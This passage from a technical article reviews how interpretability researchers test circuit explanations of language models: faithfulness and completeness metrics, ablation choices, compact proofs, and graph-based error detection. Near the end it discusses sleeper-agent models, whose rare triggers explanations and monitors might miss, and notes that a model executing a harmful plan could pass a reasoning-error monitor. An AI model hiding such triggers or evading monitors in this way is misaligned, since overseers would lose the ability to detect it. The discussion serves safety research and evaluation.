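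Gao and colleagues also tested predictions from a second circuit, which closes nested lists. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 tokens give 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore treat a long nested list as flat, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same error. The researchers also caused errors by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list.

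Even this description of the circuit omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 connections between them. In more complex tasks, single concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and think some behaviour may have no simple description.

These methods remove some of the unexplained computation and move some of it elsewhere. Switching from transcoder features to neurons mostly moves it from error nodes to units with several meanings. On simple tasks, the sparse models do have less computation that needs explaining, as the correct prediction about long lists shows. But they are different models from ordinary ones, and they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think they are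 unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

To study ordinary models, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the quotation with the other mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Each bridge works like a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations. Its translation is approximate, so an explanation of the ordinary model that relies on the bridges again has a reconstruction error.

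## Testing whether the understood parts produce the behaviour

Gao and colleagues could test their bracket circuit by predicting that long nested lists would cause the model to make mistakes. Few circuits allow such a clear prediction, so researchers usually keep the parts they have identified, ablate everything else, and check whether the model behaves as before. If it does, they call the circuit faithful.

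Suppose *m* scores the behaviour, for example by subtracting the wrong verb's logit from the right verb's. Then

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(empty))

The empty circuit is the model with every part ablated. Subtracting its score ensures that the circuit isn't credited with performance that remains even when every part is ablated. If the full model scores 4, the empty circuit 0 and the circuit 3, faithfulness is 0.75. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some parts of a model make the right answer less likely, and a circuit may leave them out.

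The formula becomes unreliable when the denominator is small. On a prompt where the model scores 0.3, the empty circuit 0.2 and the circuit 1.2, faithfulness is 1.0/0.1 = 10, although the circuit is off by only 0.9, slightly less than in the previous example. If the circuit's faithfulness is 0.4 on each of nine other prompts, the average over all ten is 1.36. This is higher than the 1 it would get for matching the model exactly, even though it recovers less than half of the behaviour on nine of the ten prompts.

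The AI Safety Camp team ran into this problem when it re-examined the subject-verb circuit for Gemma 2 2B. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.833, but most of the extreme values came from prompts where the full model had no strong preference for the right verb. The team then kept only the 16,433 prompts, out of 50,538, that the model answered correctly and with confidence, and the mean fell to 0.526. Even the new mean described a typical prompt poorly, because the circuit worked on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

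This doesn't refute Marks and colleagues' published results, because the team chose its nodes using a simpler estimate of each node's effect. The filter also removed two-thirds of the prompts, so the lower figure is weak evidence about sentences that are hard for the model.

### A circuit for choosing a name

Many of these tests come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". The researchers found 26 attention heads that seemed to account for most of this behaviour. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others direct attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name.

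The full model's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than for the wrong one. The circuit's average differed from this by 0.46, so Wang and colleagues reported that it achieved 87 percent of the model's performance. (They didn't subtract an empty circuit.)

However, they ablated only attention heads and left every MLP running. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore depends on the MLPs, a large part of the model that it doesn't explain, and the 87 percent doesn't measure this dependence because the test left them intact.

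Wang and colleagues also tested the explanation without ablating anything. If the model discards whichever name occurs twice, repeating both names should cause more errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, and the model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 percent. This is good evidence that the model relies on detecting duplicates, although they acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. Some heads also behaved on these prompts in ways that the circuit doesn't describe.

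### When either part is enough

Ablation is hard to interpret when parts of a model can stand in for each other. Suppose a later component needs the name "Mary", and heads A and B both supply it. Either one is enough, so this is an OR case. In an AND case, the component needs two different signals and does nothing unless it gets both. The outputs are:

| Working parts | OR | AND |
|---|---:|---:|
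| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Removing A from the intact model means comparing "A and B" with "B only". In the OR case, removing either part alone leaves the output at 1, so neither gets credit, although the output depends entirely on the two of them. In the AND case, removing either part lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each gets full credit.

Restoring A after ablating both parts compares "neither" with "A only". In the OR case the output rises from 0 to 1, so A gets full credit. In the AND case it stays at 0, so A gets none. Removal tests whether a part is necessary while everything else works, and restoration tests whether it is enough by itself, so there is no reason to expect the same result from both.

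Most methods for finding circuits remove parts from an intact model. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain that these methods miss parts in OR cases, where either A or B is enough to produce the behaviour. A method that uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once will find neither A nor B. A greedy method, which tests one part at a time and removes those that seem unnecessary, will drop A and then keep B, because B is essential once A is gone. If it tests B first, it will keep A instead, so two runs on the same model can produce different circuits.

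Chen and colleagues propose running both procedures and comparing the connections they find. A connection that matters only on removal belongs to an AND case, and one that matters only on restoration belongs to an OR case. If it matters both times, they call it an ADDER, because each part contributes its own share, as in 2 + 3. In GPT-2 small, on the task with names, they found that OR cases almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND cases typically joined heads with different ones.

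Circuits also varied less from run to run. For one search method, the average number of differences between two 1,000-connection circuits fell by about 90. But the sorting rule has only three categories, so it will mislabel a component that responds when exactly one of its inputs is active. It can also mistake ADDERs for AND or OR cases if one of the procedures selects many more connections than the other.

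### Completeness and backup parts

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small has spare parts of this kind. They knocked out all the name mover heads at once and expected the task to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads had taken over the copying. The researchers picked out the eight with the strongest effect, called them backup name mover heads, and added them to the circuit.

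Researchers call this self-repair. It differs from a plain OR case because the backup heads changed their behaviour after the name movers were ablated, whereas A and B in the table do the same thing throughout. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model learned to compensate because its training used dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network. An ablation measures what the model loses after other parts have compensated, so a small effect doesn't show that the ablated part was idle.

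A faithful circuit can leave out these spare parts altogether. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced a second test, circuit completeness. (The graph completeness score, despite its name, measures something else.) For any set *K* of the circuit's parts, removing *K* from the circuit should have the same result as removing it from the full model:

incompleteness = |*F*(circuit without *K*) − *F*(model without *K*)|

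Here *F* is the average score on the task. Suppose a circuit for the OR case contains only A. It is perfectly faithful, because A alone gives the right output. But if *K* is A, the circuit without *K* scores 0, while the model without *K* still scores 1 because of B. The incompleteness is therefore 1, which shows that the circuit is missing a part.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so nobody could test them all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, and the circuit looked complete. They then ran a greedy search for the most damaging subsets, and the incompleteness reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's normal score. These subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning. As with the adversarial tests by Bushnaq and colleagues, it's unclear how much robustness to such a search to require.

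A comparison with a simpler circuit shows why faithfulness wasn't enough. The simpler circuit left out the backup heads and some heads that make the right name less likely, yet it was at least as faithful as the full circuit by Wang and colleagues' measure. Testing random subsets was enough to show that it was incomplete, but the two circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

Chen and colleagues use a version of completeness that takes less computation. They remove the whole circuit from the model and check whether the model then fails the task. In an OR case, where either of two parts is enough, this test detects that the circuit is missing one of them, because the model can still do the task. In an AND case, where both parts are necessary, a circuit with only one of them passes because removing it breaks the task, even though the circuit could not do the task by itself.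 Anyone who relies on this version therefore still needs to test faithfulness.

### How the ablation affects the score

The 87 percent figure depends on how Wang and colleagues did the ablation. They replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages, and treated the same head at different positions in the sentence as separate parts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, changed these choices one by one:

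- Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores.
- Using values from one other prompt instead of averages gave lower scores.
- Ignoring positions also gave lower scores.
- Averaging over more prompts to get the replacement values gave higher scores.

Ablating connections at the positions named in the circuit most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the model, and it gave a median score well over 100 percent. Dividing for each prompt and then averaging gave a considerably higher result than averaging the scores first and then dividing, as Wang and colleagues did. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because of small denominators again.

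Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same settings. They don't think there is always a correct choice, because the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to do. Replacing a head's output with its average removes the information about *which* name to write but keeps the information that a name comes next, because all the prompts used for the averages need a name at the end. Replacing it with zero removes both, so the circuit has to compute that a name comes next as well as which name it is.

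Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on tiny models compiled from written programs, whose true algorithms are known. One model reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every prompt. The connection doesn't count as part of the circuit if the test is to swap in its value from another prompt, since that changes nothing, but it does count if the test is to set it to zero, since that destroys the position information and breaks the model. Three automatic search methods had seemed to get this circuit partly wrong. When Miller and colleagues compared each method's result with the circuit defined by the same kind of ablation the method used, all three matched perfectly.

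### Comparing circuits with chance

It is hard to judge a score of 87 percent without knowing what an arbitrary set of parts would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three requirements for an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

1. **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better on about half of the prompts. They allowed anything from 40 to 60 percent.
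2. **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the scores of what is left should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
3. **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit.

The tests covered six published circuits. The two from compiled models met the requirements. Of the four that researchers had discovered in trained models, an induction circuit passed the tests for independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed the test for minimality. The circuit for names and the circuit for comparing years passed none of the tests. About 20 percent of the connections in the names circuit, and about half in the years circuit, could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

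Even so, both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections. The equivalence test is also very strict, since a circuit that is always slightly worse than the model fails it, however small the gap. But Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault, so passing them is fairly weak evidence.

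One of their results is a reason for caution about judging a circuit only by the damage its removal does. Removing either the names circuit or the circuit for years did more damage than ablating the entire model when the replacement values came from altered prompts. Shi and colleagues think that the measure reflects quirks of the test data under this kind of ablation. The pattern disappeared when the replacement values were zeros.

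### How the prompts affect the circuit

A connection can seem helpful or harmful depending on the choice of prompts. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, estimated every connection's effect in each of 10 samples of prompts from the same task. In GPT-2 on the names task, 9.1 percent of the connections appeared helpful in some samples and harmful in others, as did 6.5 percent in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions.

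Nikankin and colleagues tried to filter out unstable connections by resampling the prompts and keeping a connection only if a confidence interval for its effect stayed on one side of a threshold. If *μ* is the mean effect over *τ* resamples and *σ* is the standard deviation, their 95 percent interval is

*μ* ± 1.96 · *σ*/√*τ*

This interval is too narrow for the purpose. The spread between resamples, *σ*, estimates the uncertainty in the effect, while dividing it by √*τ* gives only the uncertainty in the average of the resamples. With 10 resamples, the interval is about a third of the width it should be, so some connections with an uncertain sign will get through.

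The filtered circuits did the task better on the validation data in all six combinations of model and task that Nikankin and colleagues tried, but in four of the six they matched the full model less closely. This is possible because the full model contains parts that reduce its performance, so a circuit without them can outperform it. Such a circuit may suit a developer who wants a small network that does the task, but it is a worse explanation of the full model.

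### Consistency and specificity

Averages over many prompts can also hide that the model uses different parts on different prompts, or the same parts for every task. Li and Subramani measured both in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the names task and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they built a separate circuit from the 10 percent of parts with the highest attribution scores. They then defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

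They did this once with whole attention heads and MLPs, which they call components, and once with individual MLP neurons. The main results, using a slope-based attribution method, were:

| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of a typical example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

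The component circuits were consistent from one example to the next, but hardly specific to a task. Ablating another task's circuit, such as the one for addition, would damage a task about as much as ablating its own. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of these were entire MLPs. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but varied between examples, and almost all the neurons in a typical example's circuit were missing from the task's circuit.

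Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of parts of the same size and type, to check that the ablations weren't harmful merely because they removed a lot of the model. Most circuits mattered considerably more than the random set, but ablating the neuron circuit for the names task left accuracy on that task unchanged, and the circuits for Boolean logic mattered little at either level.

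In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, SAE features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

In Li and Subramani's experiment, changing the attribution method changed which components were in a circuit more than changing the task did. They repeated the experiment with a second method and measured the overlap between circuits as the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts in either circuit. For the same task, the two methods' component circuits had an overlap of 0.23. If each circuit had 20 components, they would share seven or eight. The first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, which would mean about 14 shared components.

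Li and Subramani suggest that models could be reusing general operations, such as retrieving information from earlier in a text, and that this may help them to generalise. The shared components might therefore not be a flaw in the method. But then a researcher who finds the same heads in two circuits can't conclude that the two tasks share an algorithm, because the heads may be necessary for everything the model does.

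### Predicting the effect of a change

An attribution graph is a more detailed claim than a list of parts, because each arrow is a prediction about what will happen if one feature changes. Ameisen and colleagues tested these predictions on 20 prompts. They ablated each feature in the original model and measured how much the later features changed. They then ranked the pairs of features by influence in the graph and by measured effect. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

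This is reasonably good, but the comparison used absolute values, so the correlation would be no lower if a graph showed one feature strengthening another that it actually suppresses. The correlation also depends only on how the effects rank, not on how large they are.

For a stricter test, they made the same small change in the original model and in the local replacement model, the corrected copy that the graph describes, and compared how the activations shifted. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared error was about 40 percent. These figures would result if the original's activation moved by (5, 0) and the copy's by (4, 3). Both shifts have a length of 5, so the cosine similarity is (5 × 4)/(5 × 5) = 0.8. The difference between them is (1, −3), with a squared length of 10, which is 40 percent of 25.

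The errors compounded over later layers. The direction of the shift gradually became less accurate, but its size could become wildly wrong, especially with the largest dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the cause is that the copy freezes the numbers by which the model normalises its activations. Because the errors compound, a graph is more reliable about effects one layer later than about effects at the end of a long path. These comparisons also froze the attention patterns in both models, so they don't test changes that work by redirecting attention.

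The individual experiments that support Anthropic's case studies need similar care. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting B, and B exciting C. If a researcher suppresses A while the attention patterns are frozen, B will almost certainly fall. The arrow from A to B already describes that fixed, linear effect, so the informative result is whether C falls too.

Ameisen and colleagues also often had to push features well beyond zero to change what the model wrote. In the "National Digital Analytics Group" example, where the model has to add "DAG" after an "N", suppressing the group of features for "say _A" had little effect at a strength of −1 and a visible effect at −5. They usually tried several layers and reported the one where the intervention worked best. Such experiments are good evidence that a feature can push the output in the expected direction, but weaker evidence of how much it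 contributed without intervention.

### Different explanations that pass the same tests

More than one circuit may pass all of a study's tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves this for a small OR model. The model takes an input of 0 or 1, two parts (A and B) each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. When everything outside the circuit is set to zero, A alone, B alone, and A and B together all give the right output for both inputs, so faithfulness can't distinguish the three circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the correct one, A and B together, and leaves a tie between the other two.

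Intervening on one part at a time shows which circuit is correct. If A is set to 0 when the input is 1, the model still outputs 1 because B is working, but the circuit that contains only A outputs 0. Setting B to 0 rules out the circuit that contains only B in the same way. Only the circuit with both parts matches the model's output every time.

That works because the model has just two parts, so someone can try everything. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) used networks small enough to list all the candidate explanations, and tested them against the criteria that interpretability researchers normally use. Incompatible explanations passed, both for where in the network a computation took place and for what algorithm it carried out. In a large language model, nobody can list the alternatives, so a researcher who finds one good explanation usually doesn't know how many others would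 have done as well.

Some of this variety is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a simpler model whose output stays within a chosen error of the circuit's output on the task. A circuit can have several correct interpretations because people can describe it in more or less detail, as with Clock and Pizza. At the extreme, the definition counts a circuit as an interpretation of itself with zero error, even though this doesn't explain how the circuit works.

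*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique and accepting any explanation that lets people predict or control the model. Under that standard, two different circuits would be equally acceptable if they supported the same predictions. But when *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analysis in defensible ways, the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they were more than different descriptions of the same computation.

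## What a partial explanation supports about safety

People who settle on one explanation of a model often want to use it to judge whether the model is safe. A partial explanation seems to offer a simple argument:

1. Researchers understand most of the model's computation.
2. The part they understand is harmless.
3. So the model is probably harmless.

The first premise usually rests on an average over ordinary inputs. Suppose that, on average, features account for 95 percent of the influence on a model's outputs. If error terms accounted for all of the influence on one prompt in 10,000, that average would fall by only about 0.01 percentage points. The scrambled request for malware, where almost all the nodes on the user's words were error nodes, suggests that such prompts exist. Even an unexplained remainder of ordinary size can decide an output, as it did in the choice between tokens A and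 B.

Whether a part of a model is harmless can depend on what later parts do with its output, so the second premise is wrong that each part is harmless or harmful by itself. For example, a feature that detects security flaws in code is useful both for fixing the flaws and for exploiting them. Some of the later parts that determine how it is used may be in the unexplained remainder.

The conclusion also needs a reason to think the remainder resembles the rest of the model. It probably doesn't, because dictionaries tend to miss rare features. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The trigger is rare by design, so a dictionary trained on ordinary text could easily lack a feature for it.

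### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to get a guarantee out of an explanation. They prove statements of this form:

average score over all inputs ≥ *b*

One can prove a statement about a model's average behavior by running the model on every input, which gives the exact average but takes a lot of computation. An explanation should allow a shorter proof because it shows which cases don't need separate checks.

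The models were 151 tiny transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, with one attention head and no MLP. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so checking them all was feasible, and on average the models got 99.92 percent right. The explanation is short. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, then copies whatever it attends to.

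One shortcut relies on the head taking a weighted average of the four numbers' contributions. Gross and colleagues prove that the model must get an input right if it gets a set of simpler inputs right. Each simpler input keeps the largest number and the last number and adds at most one other. For 12, 7, 50, 30, the simpler inputs include 12, 12, 50, 30 and 7, 7, 50, 30. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power.

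Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation, and they have to allow for everything it leaves out. In an ordinary faithfulness test, researchers might replace the unexplained parts with averages. A proof has to give them the values that would hurt the model most, which Gross and colleagues call a "pessimal ablation". These are some of their results:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
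|---|---:|---:|
| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking all combinations of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |

The direct path takes the last number to the output without going through the attention head. The proof guarantees that the model is right on 61 percent of inputs. The model also gets almost all of the other 39 percent right, but the proof can't show this.

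### How unexplained noise loosens the bound

Much of the loss comes from treating related quantities as independent. Suppose one part of a model adds *y* to a score and another subtracts *y*, where *y* can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 0. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately gets 0 for the first and −10 for the second, so it can only guarantee a total of at least −10. A proof that takes into account that both parts depend on the same *y* can combine them first and guarantee 0. When Gross and colleagues left out a trick of this kind, their guarantee fell from 70.2 percent to 34.9 percent.

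Sometimes nobody knows of any such relationship. The models compute attention scores by multiplying several matrices. One component of the product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so simplifying the product loses little. Simplifying each matrix first would save computation, but it leaves a small error in each. The proof must then allow for these errors combining in the worst possible way, which makes the bound on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the real error and the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues call such errors "structureless noise" and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't build up in practice.

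A part of a model that hardly affects its performance can still ruin a guarantee. The direct path contributes almost nothing to the models' performance, but when Gross and colleagues used a cruder method to bound what was left over after simplifying that path, the guarantee fell from 63 percent to 0.0003 percent, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

A proof has to allow for the worst that every unexplained component could do. That is right if a component might contain a trigger, but it means that harmless noise weakens the guarantee as much as a real threat would. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could estimate what noise typically does instead of assuming the worst. The estimate might be much closer to the truth, but anyone using it to judge safety would again have to assume that the unexplained components were typical.

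The 95.3 percent proof also leaves nearly 800,000 inputs without a guarantee and doesn't identify them. This hardly matters for a toy model, but a proof about safety would need to cover the rare inputs too. Somebody would first have to define "harmless" as precisely as "the largest of four numbers".

### Later proofs

A proof can still be a good test of an explanation. Two research teams had given different accounts of how small networks learn to combine permutations, which are reorderings of a set of objects. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) could not get a useful guarantee from either account. They combined the two into a third account and wrote a program that uses it to compute a lower bound on a network's accuracy. For permutations of five objects, the program ran three times faster than checking every pair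 of permutations, and it guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks.

Wu and colleagues designed the program so that its bound never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever explanation someone gives it. A mistaken explanation can therefore make the guarantee useless but not false, which is a considerable advantage over a faithfulness score. A low bound may mean that the network works differently from the explanation, or only that the proof is too loose.

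Proofs also cover a part of the addition networks that earlier studies left unexplained. Those studies found formulas for the outputs but did not show how the MLP produced them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains this step and supports the explanation with a formal proof. As Wu and colleagues summarise it, the MLP's neurons together approximate an integral, much as one can estimate the area under a curve by adding up narrow strips.

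People had to write all these proofs by hand for each kind of model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general recipe for building one from a crosscoder, the kind of dictionary that covers several layers at once. If *ε*(*l*) is the largest possible error at layer *l*, then

*ε*(*l*) ≤ *K* · *ε*(*l* − 1) + *δ*(*l*)

where *K* is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and *δ*(*l*) is the new error that the crosscoder introduces there. With *K* = 3 and a new error of 0.01 per layer, the bound grows from 0.01 after one layer to 0.04, 0.13, 0.40, 1.21 and finally 3.64 after six. The real error might stay close to 0.01 throughout.

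The recipe gives informative bounds within a single MLP layer but no useful guarantee for a whole model, even one with only 33 million parameters. Part of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron, and their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Training crosscoders to let one feature dominate each neuron reduced this error. Keeping only the dominant feature then preserved 63 percent of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary crosscoder.

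Other researchers prove narrower statements. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits that provably agree with a model over a continuous region of inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both this approach and the compact proofs still work only on small models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines whether a mechanism found on one input persists when the input changes slightly. Proof that it does would improve on a graph for a single prompt, but a trigger could easily lie outside the region the proof covers.

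*BlockCert* (2025) issued certificates for parts of a larger model, TinyLlama, a language model with about a billion parameters. It uses a theorem that the proof checker Lean has verified, but the error bounds for each block come from measurements, so an unusual prompt could still produce a larger error than any the researchers observed.

### What the Complexity Gap Theorem proves

Some researchers argue that a complete and simple explanation is impossible anyway. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, defines an AI system as a function *f* from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function *g* that approximates it. The complexity of a function, written *K*(*f*), is the length of the shortest program that computes it. (This *K* has nothing to do with the one for layers.) The Complexity Gap Theorem then states:

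if *K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*) − *c*, there is an input *x* for which *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*)

where *c* is a constant that depends only on the choice of programming language. The proof takes two lines. If *g* agreed with *f* on every input, the short program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *f* would not need a longer one.

The theorem applies only to explanations that predict the model's output on every input, and it measures simplicity by program length. It doesn't cover an attribution graph for one prompt or the claim that a model never uses a certain feature to choose a refund, since neither is meant to predict every output. No one can calculate *K*(*f*) in general, so researchers can't use the theorem to measure how far a particular explanation falls short.

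More importantly, the theorem guarantees only one disagreement between the explanation and the model. Suppose a model answers "yes" to everything except one random string of 10,000 characters, to which it answers "no". Any program that computes the model exactly has to contain the string, so it must be long. The explanation "it always answers yes" is short but wrong on that one input. The theorem applies equally whether the string is gibberish that nobody will ever type, in which case the mistake is irrelevant, or a trigger that a developer planted, in which case the mistake may be the most important fact about the model.

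Rao distinguishes worst-case error from average error, but argues that any simpler explanation must have an average error above zero. This is wrong when the simpler explanation fails only on inputs that never occur. In the example, the explanation "it always answers yes" has an average error of zero as long as nobody types the string.

Another of Rao's results is too strong. It implies that, for a random function that gives "yes" or "no" for each of 2ⁿ inputs, almost any explanation shorter than the full list of answers must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. But if an explanation listed three-quarters of the answers and we guessed the rest, about half of the guesses would be wrong, which is an eighth of all inputs. The proof holds for explanations up to roughly 18 percent of the length of the full list.

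*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) gives an especially clear example of the gap between complexity and importance. It takes a simple probability distribution and slightly changes the probabilities of two very complicated outputs. Describing the new distribution can take an arbitrarily long program, but the simple one still predicts it almost perfectly on average.

The unexplained part of a model is not necessarily the important part. Cheng (2026) infers that it is in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, arguing that a full set of readable rules for a language model would amount to an expert system, a kind of program that people wrote in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and turning their knowledge into if-then rules. Expert systems were much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such rules can exist. But expert systems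 were weak because of the particular rules people managed to write. A rule set that reproduced a language model's outputs would be as capable as the model, though it might be far too long for anyone to read.

Rao's work suggests that a local explanation, which covers only some inputs, can be much simpler than a global one and still be accurate on those inputs.

### Explaining only what training changed

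Researchers can make a smaller claim by explaining only the difference between two models, as *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* does for base models and their reasoning versions. Its adapters keep the base model's MLPs and add features for what the reasoning model's MLPs do differently.

On text written by a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, the base model's top prediction for the next token differed from the reasoning model's 39.2 percent of the time. Adapters averaging ten active features per token reduced this to 9.2 percent. Ordinary transcoders, which explain a whole MLP, typically need 20 to 200 active features.

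The researchers used the adapters to study why reasoning models so often write "wait" and start again. They traced this behavior to about 5,600 features, or 2.5 percent of the total. Removing these features from the adapter cut response length by more than half and did not reduce accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the reasoning model itself also shortened its responses but slightly reduced accuracy.

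A developer who already had good reasons to trust a base model could use this method to look for problems that later training had introduced. However, the adapter explains only changes to the MLPs. Combining the reasoning model's attention layers with the base model's MLPs alone lowered the disagreement from 39.2 to 28.5 percent, so more than a quarter of the original gap came from attention changes, which the method keeps but doesn't explain. The hesitation also depended largely on computation that the base model already had. A small, harmless-looking change can put existing parts of a model to new use, so the developer can't safely judge the change without knowing something about those parts.

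### Unusual computation as a warning

A graph could also warn of errors even if nobody fully understands it. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether the shape of an attribution graph reveals mistakes in reasoning. They replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders, had the model solve problems step by step, and built a graph for each step. A classifier then predicted whether each step was wrong from statistics about its graph, such as how many features were active and how strongly they influenced the output.

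They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50 percent. The last column shows how many correct steps set off the alarm when the classifier is sensitive enough to catch 95 percent of the mistakes:

| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Boolean logic | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79% |
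| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37% |
| Maths word problems | 70.2% | 62.6% | 80% |

Only 1.2 percent of the arithmetic steps were mistakes, so 10,000 steps would contain about 120. The classifier would catch 114 of them, which is impressive, but it would also flag almost 3,700 correct steps, or about 32 for every mistake it caught.

The classifier did not transfer well between tasks. After training on arithmetic, it scored 57 percent on word problems, and after training on Boolean logic it scored 44 percent, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together fixed most of this. So the classifier needed training examples of a particular kind of failure to recognise it.

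Zhao and colleagues plotted the graph statistics in two dimensions and found that the mistakes clustered inside the range of correct steps, while some correct steps occupied a separate region. An alarm for unusual graphs, intended to detect failures that nobody has seen before, might therefore go off mostly on correct reasoning. A model that competently carried out a harmful plan might also make no reasoning mistakes for the classifier to find.

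The study doesn't settle whether the unexplained share itself predicts mistakes. The classifier's inputs included the total and average influence of error nodes, but Zhao and colleagues don't report a test of these two numbers alone. They removed the whole group of influence and activation statistics, which lowered the arithmetic score from 92.5 to 88.3 percent. That group also included many statistics about ordinary features, so it's unclear how much of the drop, if any, came from removing the error-node statistics.

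The graphs did help the researchers correct individual mistakes. While calculating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph contained a very active feature associated with multiplication. When Zhao and colleagues set that feature to zero, the model added first and reached the right answer, 147. They present this as a proof of concept and say the method takes too much computation for routine use.

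Sleeper agents may be a more direct test of such alarms. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports early evidence of significant interactions between features in these models and suggests monitoring interactions to detect anomalies. As with the graph classifier, the usefulness of such a monitor would depend on how often ordinary prompts set it off.

### Assurance or extra evidence

Researchers disagree about how much interpretability could eventually prove. Wu and colleagues take the ambitious view that any rigorous knowledge of a model's mechanism should yield a guarantee about its performance. *Interactions between crosscoder features* likewise presents its method as a way to formally verify how much of a model's behaviour a crosscoder explains, though it acknowledges that current errors are too large. On this view, guarantees for large models are weak because the explanations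 are poor, and better explanations should give tighter bounds.

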